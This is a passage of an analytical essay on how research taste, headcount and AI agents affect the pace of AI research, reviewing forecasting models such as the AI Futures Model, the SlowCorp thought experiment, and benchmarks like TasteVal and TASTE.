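The 12 later answers give a little evidence about the shape of the tail. In a lognormal distribution, taste rises by the same factor with every standard deviation. To test this, the team calculated the rise per standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale, from the 90th percentile to the top, and divided it by the rise per standard deviation from the median to the top. A lognormal would give a ratio of 1, and a Pareto distribution about 1.3. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top person is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100. The answers fit a lognormal better, but 12 guesses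 are very few. A member of the team also said that at least two respondents to one of the project's surveys seemed to confuse faster work with faster overall progress.

### Leaders who choose for everyone else

The AI Futures Model uses the average research taste of everyone at a company. A reader objected that the top 0.3% of people surely contribute more than their share of the average, because they can set research directions for others. A developer replied that the team had meant to replace the average but ran out of time. A more faithful version would need to track each person's computing budget.

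The objection can change the answer about a hundredfold. Suppose that three people in a laboratory of 1,000 have 3.7 times the median taste. They hold about 1% of the laboratory's total taste, and replacing them with median researchers would reduce that total by 0.7%. If the same three people choose every experiment and the others only carry out those choices, replacing them would slow progress by 73%.

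Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates give the best people more weight than a sum of abilities would. They guess that a real company would go 2.5 times as fast if all its staff were as good as the best. An all-best company is 6.25 times as fast as an all-median one, so the real company is 2.5 times as fast as the all-median company. Adding up individual contributions, using the table's figures for overall ability, would make it only 17% to 31% faster than the all-median company. This result rests on a guess, but it implies that people above the median do much more than produce their own results.

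As in the theory of knowledge hierarchies, a better leader makes an ordinary engineer more useful. A newcomer who expects to choose their own experiments is worth less, because the leader has better uses for the chips.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

People find it hard to imagine how much a company would gain from vastly more and better researchers. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland suggest first asking how much the company would lose from fewer and worse ones. They describe three imaginary companies with the same total computing power, equal to ten million H100s (a common AI chip) running for a year.

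| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Median of a leading AI company | Like a leading company that has expanded quickly | World's 100 best |
| Time to work | One week | One year | 50 years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. By analogy, they expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times.

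SlowCorp has a fifth as many staff as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many. Greenblatt and Lifland made the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp larger because extra people help less in a bigger company. The two steps increase progress by about the same factor if progress scales with headcount to the power of 0.7 up to 4,000 people and 0.3 beyond that, since 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2.

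These exponents play the same role as λ and imply that the marginal researcher is worth 70% of the average in a company with fewer than 4,000 researchers and 30% in a larger one. Greenblatt and Lifland chose them to make the comparison cautious, and the marginal researcher's value is unlikely to drop so suddenly at 4,000. But λ could plausibly fall as companies grow. That would explain why the Forethought interviewees expected so little from 900 times the labour, even if the next doubling of labour at a real laboratory helps a good deal.

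The tenfold guess is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures. Cutting the staff to a fifth slows SlowCorp by a factor of 3.1. If losing everyone above the median slows it by another factor of 2.5, the combined slowdown is 7.7, and having a fiftieth of the time would add a factor of only 1.3. Either the true slowdown is far more than tenfold, as the wording "at most a tenth" allows, or losing the best people slows the company by less than a factor of 2.5.

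Greenblatt and Lifland concede that gains and losses may not be symmetrical, particularly because of the best researchers. SlowCorp has the same median researcher as NormalCorp but lacks its exceptional people. AutomatedCorp has a much better median researcher, but its best people are no better than NormalCorp's. If a company needs only a few exceptional people, losing them does great harm, while raising the median brings little benefit. They could have made the steps symmetrical by improving everyone by the same amount, but readers would then have had to imagine researchers better than any human.

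Another asymmetry may be that people and chips are complements, so that losing researchers hurts more than gaining them helps. Like the critics of the CES formula, Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that today's mix of the two is special, because AI's computing power has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and are no more capable than our median researchers. To these aliens, NormalCorp would look much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. Without a specific reason to think that returns fall off right at the human level, we should expect the next step up in speed and ability to help about as much as the last.

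One reader replied that SlowCorp's 500 million chips running for a week are much less useful than 200,000 chips running for 50 years, because a training run with ten times as many chips does not finish ten times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore such differences. The reader accepted this in principle but could not ignore the intuition, and thought it explained most of why SlowCorp seemed so slow.

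The thought experiment has a greater weakness as a guide to the value of one more human researcher, because it changes time, headcount and ability all at once. It would be more useful to ask how much NormalCorp would slow down if it lost its 100 best people, and how much if it lost the other 3,900, with all its chips still running in both cases.

### Testing how people design experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) replaced some of this guessing with measurement. It gave people and AI systems eight research problems, in areas such as choosing data to train a language model. Participants described each experiment to the same AI programmer, which carried it out and reported the result. They then decided what to try next. Because participants wrote no code themselves, differences in their coding skill did not affect the results. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for 40 hours.

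Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how little computing power someone needs to reach a given score, so a researcher who needs 20 hours has twice the taste of one who needs 40. They recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn report "a large variance in human performance" but do not quantify it, so their results cannot yet be used to test the ratio of 3.7.

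Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 2.3 times the taste of the baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). If three experts attempted each problem and their taste varied as the AI Futures Model assumes, the best of the three would have about 1.4 times the median taste. Opus 5.5 would then have about 3.3 times the taste of a typical expert, which approaches the AI Futures Model's figure for one human in a thousand. Luck also affects which attempt is best, so the gap to a typical attempt could be wider.

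However, the size of the gap depends on the measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores instead of computing power, Opus 5.5's improvement on a weak starting solution was only 1.14 times the baseline's. Gains become harder to find as an attempt goes on, so a small difference in scores can correspond to a large difference in the computing power needed to reach them. Two researchers might look almost equal when compared by their results with a fixed amount of computing power, but very unequal when compared by how much it would take to match those results. A claim that one person has three times another's taste means little without a stated measure.

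Claude Opus 5.0 also scored higher with more time to think, from 0.58 at its lowest effort setting to 1.29 at its highest, a 2.2-fold difference, though the error ranges overlap. If people also choose better experiments when they have longer to think, some of the gap between researchers may come from differences in how busy they are.

An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly in salary. A newcomer whose main strength is improving a well-defined score on one chip therefore faces a much cheaper competitor. But real research problems rarely come with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's taste fell by about half, though four problems are too few to establish the size of the fall. The strongest human experts were also better at recognising noise. They first measured how much identical runs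 differed, and then ignored improvements smaller than that.

The problems may also understate how much people differ in their ability to come up with new ideas. Of the experts' final solutions, 72% combined published methods, 20% only tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed a method's structure, and none contained a new component. Competent people can do such work well without originality. Jaffe and Sherburn also did not test who picks problems worth solving.

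### Whether experts agree on good research

Nobody can score the choice of a research problem within 40 hours, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, uses experts' preferences instead of results. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers judging each proposal.

When one researcher preferred a proposal to another, other researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared these revised scores with those of researchers who had not taken part in the same conversation, and found 49% agreement overall, so discussion alone did not help. Agreement reached 68% only when the first researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, as in 65 of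 the 353 comparisons. When the first researcher was strongly confident before the discussion, agreement was 59%.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which raised estimated agreement to 77%. The best AI model matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time, so AI systems seem further behind people at judging proposals than at designing small experiments.

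If scores follow bell curves, the correlation c between two judges determines how often they agree:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

If two judges agree 53% of the time, the implied correlation between their scores is 0.09. A laboratory would then have to average the scores of about 22 such judges for the result to correlate at 0.7 with that of a second panel of the same size. Sampling error makes this number very uncertain. If the true agreement were 58%, seven judges would be enough. In either case, one interviewer's opinion of a candidate's research plan is weak evidence.

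Some judges can have good taste even when agreement between judges is low. Suppose that one proposal in every pair is better and that judges make mistakes independently. If ten judges each pick the better proposal 62% of the time, any two of them agree 53% of the time. If three of the ten pick it 95% of the time and the other seven guess, average agreement is also 53%. Distinguishing equally skilled judges from a group with a few much better ones therefore requires comparing their picks with the results of the research.

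Some features of the study probably lowered agreement. The proposals came from one AI model and had already passed several rounds of filtering, so they may have been similar in quality. Some researchers judged work outside their speciality. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of disagreements to someone misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. Careful managers can correct both kinds of error. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which need not reflect a difference in skill.

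These results cast doubt on the survey figures for taste. Someone who says that the best colleague has three times the median taste must judge taste somehow. If they judge it by proposals, a colleague might well name a different person. If they judge it by past successes, their estimate also reflects luck, computing power and help from others, as citation counts do. Figures such as 3.25 and 3.7 may therefore measure reputation as much as skill.

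If ordinary researchers agree little about which experiments to run, they probably repeat one another less. In Epoch AI's example, the very good researchers all choose the same two experiments out of ten. People whose preferences barely correlate would seldom do so, although they might still draw the same lessons from any experiment they shared. An extra researcher is then more likely to try something that colleagues would have passed over. Whether that experiment is worth the chips it uses depends on how good the choice is and how soon the laboratory can tell.

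## Forecasting models that turn researcher numbers into progress

A new researcher can help run more experiments or help choose better ones. The AI Futures Model, which predicts when AI systems will take over AI research and how fast progress will be afterwards, treats the two contributions as separate quantities. Most other forecasting models combine them into a single number of "effective researchers", which implies that enough ordinary researchers can always replace an exceptional one. That assumption matters more now that companies can run thousands of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves.

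### How the AI Futures Model works

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains the model's general structure. In the discussion, a reader who had gone through the model with its developers posted a summary of its formulas, which amount to six steps.

1. Coding consists of many tasks, some of which AI systems can do. The company divides its programmers and computing power among the tasks as well as it can, but extra work on one task hardly makes up for a shortage on another.
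2. Programmers who work in parallel get in one another's way, so the model takes roughly the square root of total coding labour. Four times as many programmers achieve what the original ones would if they worked twice as fast.
3. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. They are mild complements, in a CES formula with a σ of about 0.87.
4. The number of experiments, multiplied by the average research taste of everyone at the company, gives research effort.
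5. Research effort raises software efficiency, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find.
6. Better software makes AI systems more capable. They then do more of the coding and replace researchers whose taste is worse than theirs, which raises the average.

If coding labour has a weight of 0.4 in the third step, doubling the number of programmers lets the company run 15% more experiments. Average taste stays the same because the model uses a fixed distribution of human taste, with the 99.9th percentile at 3.7 times the median. If newcomers could lower the average, recruits with three quarters of the current average taste would cancel the gain, and weaker ones would slow the company down.

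Real companies can avoid this. A manager can have a newcomer with poor taste write code for other people's experiments, and the best researchers don't choose worse experiments because someone else has joined. Averaging therefore exaggerates the harm from ordinary newcomers. Because it gives everyone's taste equal weight, it also understates the harm from losing top people who choose experiments for others. The developers had intended to replace the average, and they acknowledge that the model doesn't really represent how human and AI taste might complement each other.

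*Pseudocode for the model*, a working document for an earlier version, describes an alternative in which ten research teams choose from a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. A team with a taste of T picks T experiments at random and runs the one expected to yield the most progress for the time it takes. If the logarithm of the experiments' value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a team with a taste of 4 gets 2.2 times as much from each experiment as a team with a taste of 1. Suppose one team has a taste of 4 and the other nine have a taste of 1. Replacing the best team with an ordinary one reduces total progress by 11% if each team chooses its own experiments, and by 55% if the best team had been choosing for all ten.

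In this version, a taste of 4 means four draws, so four ordinary teams could match the star team by pooling their random picks, as long as someone could recognise the best one. But recognising the best pick is a large part of what people mean by taste, so the formula assumes away much of the difficulty.

In the AI Futures Model, the inequality among human researchers affects the forecast even after AI systems have replaced them. AI systems' taste rises by a fixed number of human standard deviations with each doubling of "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Each standard deviation is worth more when the gap between ordinary and exceptional researchers is wider. In the median case, if only taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the one before.

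That result depends on the ratio of 3.7. If the ratio were 3.25, the figure for taste in Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, each doubling would take 33% longer than the last, with everything else unchanged. At 5.3 the doublings would take equally long, and at 6.25, the survey's figure for overall ability, each would take 6% less time than the last. Whether progress speeds up or slows down can therefore depend on a disagreement among a few survey respondents about how good their best colleagues are. The developers allow for some of this uncertainty, and the doublings get faster in 38% of their simulations. The reader who summarised the model also doubted that taste keeps rising by the same factor far above the human range. If it did, an AI system nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have 50 times that researcher's taste.

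How a model treats its inputs can change its forecast by years. With median values, the team's earlier model predicted an AI system that outperforms human programmers by January 2027, and the new one predicts it by December 2031. The team attributes about one year of the difference to including experiment compute, which the earlier model left out, and about another year to expecting slower growth in staff and computing power.

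### Models with a single number of researchers

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds human and AI labour together. According to the essay, research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. Once the two are similar in size, the total will grow at close to AI's rate. If AI systems did as much research as people and their contribution then grew tenfold, the total would rise from 2 units to 11, and with a λ of 0.75, discoveries would come 3.6 times as fast. The essay predicts less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics, so it doesn't treat labour as the only input.

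Davidson and Houlden's model also converts improvements in ability into extra researchers. A critic objected that the best AI researchers might soon make discoveries that no number of ordinary people could make. Davidson replied with an example in which raising researchers' ability by one standard deviation or tripling their number makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If each further standard deviation speeds up progress by the same factor, an improvement in ability that makes progress ten times as fast is equivalent to having about 510 times as many researchers.

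Davidson agrees that no crowd of average people could achieve this. He thinks the model makes two unrealistic assumptions, that ability is equivalent to numbers and that larger numbers keep helping, and he hopes they roughly cancel out. This defence works for AI systems that become more able, but not for a laboratory that hires 510 times as many people or runs 510 times as many copies of the same agent, because then only the second assumption applies.

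The conversion rate is also uncertain. Davidson had assumed that ten times as much effective training compute would make AI researchers' progress four times as fast. When he recalculated the speedup from Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey and another forecaster's estimate, he got only 2.2 times.

Models that include computing power limit how much extra researchers can speed up progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a CES formula in which progress cannot exceed about 30 times today's pace, however many AI researchers a company adds, unless it also adds chips. That ceiling implies roughly equal weights on labour and computing power. Doubling labour then speeds up progress by 40%, and multiplying it by 100 makes progress six times as fast. Some forecasters go further and assume, for simplicity, that experiment compute alone drives software progress,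 in which case another researcher adds nothing.

### One forecast under successive assumptions

The table shows what happens if a laboratory doubles its headcount. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real laboratory.

| Assumption added | Rate of discovery | An advance due in 12 months | Marginal researcher's value as a share of the average |
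|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes equally and independently | 2.00 | 6.0 months | 1 |
| Researchers duplicate one another's work (λ = 0.75) | 1.68 | 7.1 months | 0.75 |
| The best people enter first, from a pool with α = 2 | 1.30 | 9.3 months | 0.38 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.4 and computing power stays fixed (σ = 1) | 1.11 | 10.8 months | 0.15 |

Each assumption multiplies the exponent on headcount, so the last row is 2^(0.75 × 0.5 × 0.4), or 2^0.15. The differences between rows grow with every doubling of headcount. After three doublings, the laboratory makes discoveries 4.8 times as fast if duplication is the only problem, but 1.4 times as fast under all the assumptions.

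The third row assumes perfect sorting, which is close to the worst case for quality dilution. If newcomers were as able as the existing staff, the final figure would be 1.23 instead of 1.11. With perfect sorting, if the laboratory doubled both its staff and its chips, discoveries would come 1.52 times as fast. Doubling the chips alone would give 1.37, so the new people would still add only 11%.

The calculation is valid only if the λ of 0.75 measures duplication alone. A λ estimated from past headcounts would already include the loss from weaker newcomers, so the calculation would count that loss twice.

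### AI agents as additional researchers

The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) counts AI agents as staff. It predicts that the leading laboratories' effective workforces will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, then to hundreds of thousands. If agents were interchangeable with the average researcher and λ were 0.75, a workforce ten times as large would make progress 5.6 times as fast. If the table's weight of 0.4 on labour were also applied, with no extra experiment compute, progress would be only twice as fast.

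In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) rejects this way of counting because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and also finds it implausible that many copies of a less capable AI system could replace a more capable one.

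In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many complementary tasks. AI systems can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. For AI research to keep accelerating without more chips or people, AI must improve in two ways:

- It must become able to do more of the tasks. Otherwise a growing supply of agents would work on the same tasks, and the ones that only people can do would hold everything up.
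- It must do more work per chip. Otherwise a fixed supply of agents would have to spread over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of improvement, and both must exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for the work done per chip. These estimates are very uncertain, and the two returns exceeded 1 together in only 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability.

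The model only partly avoids the problem Tadepalli criticises. Within a single task, many poor attempts can still replace one excellent attempt, as Tadepalli concedes. Tadepalli also measures the past growth of research effort by the number of staff. If their average ability fell by 10% a year, effort grew more slowly than headcount, and the second return would be 1.22 instead of 1.07. The forecast about AI agents therefore depends on how good recent human recruits were. The model also ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Choosing which large experiments to run may take only an afternoon, but exceptional people could matter most for that task.

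Evidence on whether many agents can replace a few good researchers comes partly from the public competition to train GPT-2 quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours and costs roughly $2,500. It then ran six agents on a version of the program that people had already improved 78 times. The "expenditure horizon", METR's term for the budget above which human work is better value, ranged from $0 to $3,000 depending on the agent. The best agents therefore matched people up to the equivalent of about 20 hours of human work, after which they fell behind and running them for more time was no longer a substitute for hiring a person.

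The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress, as their apparent improvements were noise. The best models METR tested, such as Claude Opus 4.8, are no longer the newest. In Jaffe and Sherburn's later tests, Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed human experts at a small fraction of the cost, but on problems whose solutions nobody had spent years improving. METR tested agents working alone, so its results don't show how much the agents help people.

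Less well-defined research has been harder for agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors reviewed and rejected both results. Two cases are too few to generalise from, and a reviewer who has already answered a question may be hard to please.

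The opposite view starts from the claim that most science is incremental. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), groups of agents worked on topics ranging from narrow questions to whole fields. Within a few weeks they produced notes, paper drafts, proofs and code that would take the researchers months to review. The article concludes that agents can already do much of the incremental work in theoretical fields. If the Ortega hypothesis is right, this would be a large contribution even if no agent ever had a brilliant idea. But the volume of unreviewed work is weak evidence of how much of it is correct or useful.

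Agents may also be getting better at research judgement. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a good next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how far each task was automated. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted the work into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time it takes. The 26% therefore measures share of staff time, not the value of the work. If staff spend a thousand hours programming for every hour choosing a research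 direction, programming gets a thousand times the weight, even if the choice of direction determines most of the result.

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate AI's overall effect on research without counting AI systems as people. They ask how much each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on many tests, raises the productivity of AI research. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point added at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, although the figure has risen recently. A ten-point rise would make research 2.4 times as productive at 9% per point, compared with four times at 15%.

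Such self-reports are weak evidence, and two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. One bottleneck they considered is a shortage of human labour, which would arise if agents lacked research taste.

### What agents do to the value of an ordinary researcher

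Tadepalli's formula can also show how the value of one more person changes as agents improve. Suppose agents supply ten times as much labour as a laboratory's human researchers, and σ between tasks is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. The table leaves out duplication and sets both the laboratory's output and the value of one more person to 1 before agents arrive.

| Share of tasks agents can do | Research output | Value of one more person | Effect of 1% more people |
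|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 25% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.96% |
| 50% | 4.3 | 3.5 | 0.81% |
| 75% | 9.0 | 3.7 | 0.42% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 0.09% |

At first, agents make people more valuable, because each person can concentrate on tasks that agents can't do. Once agents can do nearly everything, a person is one more worker among many. With a λ of 0.75, when agents can do half of the tasks, one more person would add 2.4 times as much to the rate of discovery as before there were agents. When agents can do all of the tasks, one more person would add only about half as much as before there were agents.

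These figures assume that the newcomer can do whatever the agents can't. If the remaining tasks are choosing research directions and spotting misleading results, the gain goes mostly to exceptional researchers, and an ordinary recruit may be worth less than before. If the remaining task is checking the agents' work, many more people could be useful. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company describes a future in which 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Each would be extremely productive, but the company might have little reason to hire another hundred.

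Checking whether code works is different from judging whether a result matters. In Baig and colleagues' study, AI safety researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only slightly more often than chance. A laboratory that hires ordinary researchers to sort through ideas from thousands of agents may therefore get little useful guidance. Hiring reviewers to check proofs, reproduce experiments and look for errors would probably be more useful, at least until AI systems can do this reliably too.

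The case for adding a researcher is weakest for newcomers who would mainly propose and run more experiments. They would compete with agents for the same chips, and experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs. Companies are also buying much more agent labour for the researchers they already have. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. At that rate, 250 working days would come to $150,000, far less than the roughly $1 million a typical researcher at a leading company earns.

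The period in which agents make ordinary researchers more valuable could be short. In Tadepalli's baseline, the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 131 days, and each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. At that rate, a laboratory would go from the table's 50% row to its last row in about eight months, before many new recruits had learned the job. Real research may take longer to automate than the tasks METR uses to measure this trend, particularly where nobody can score the result.
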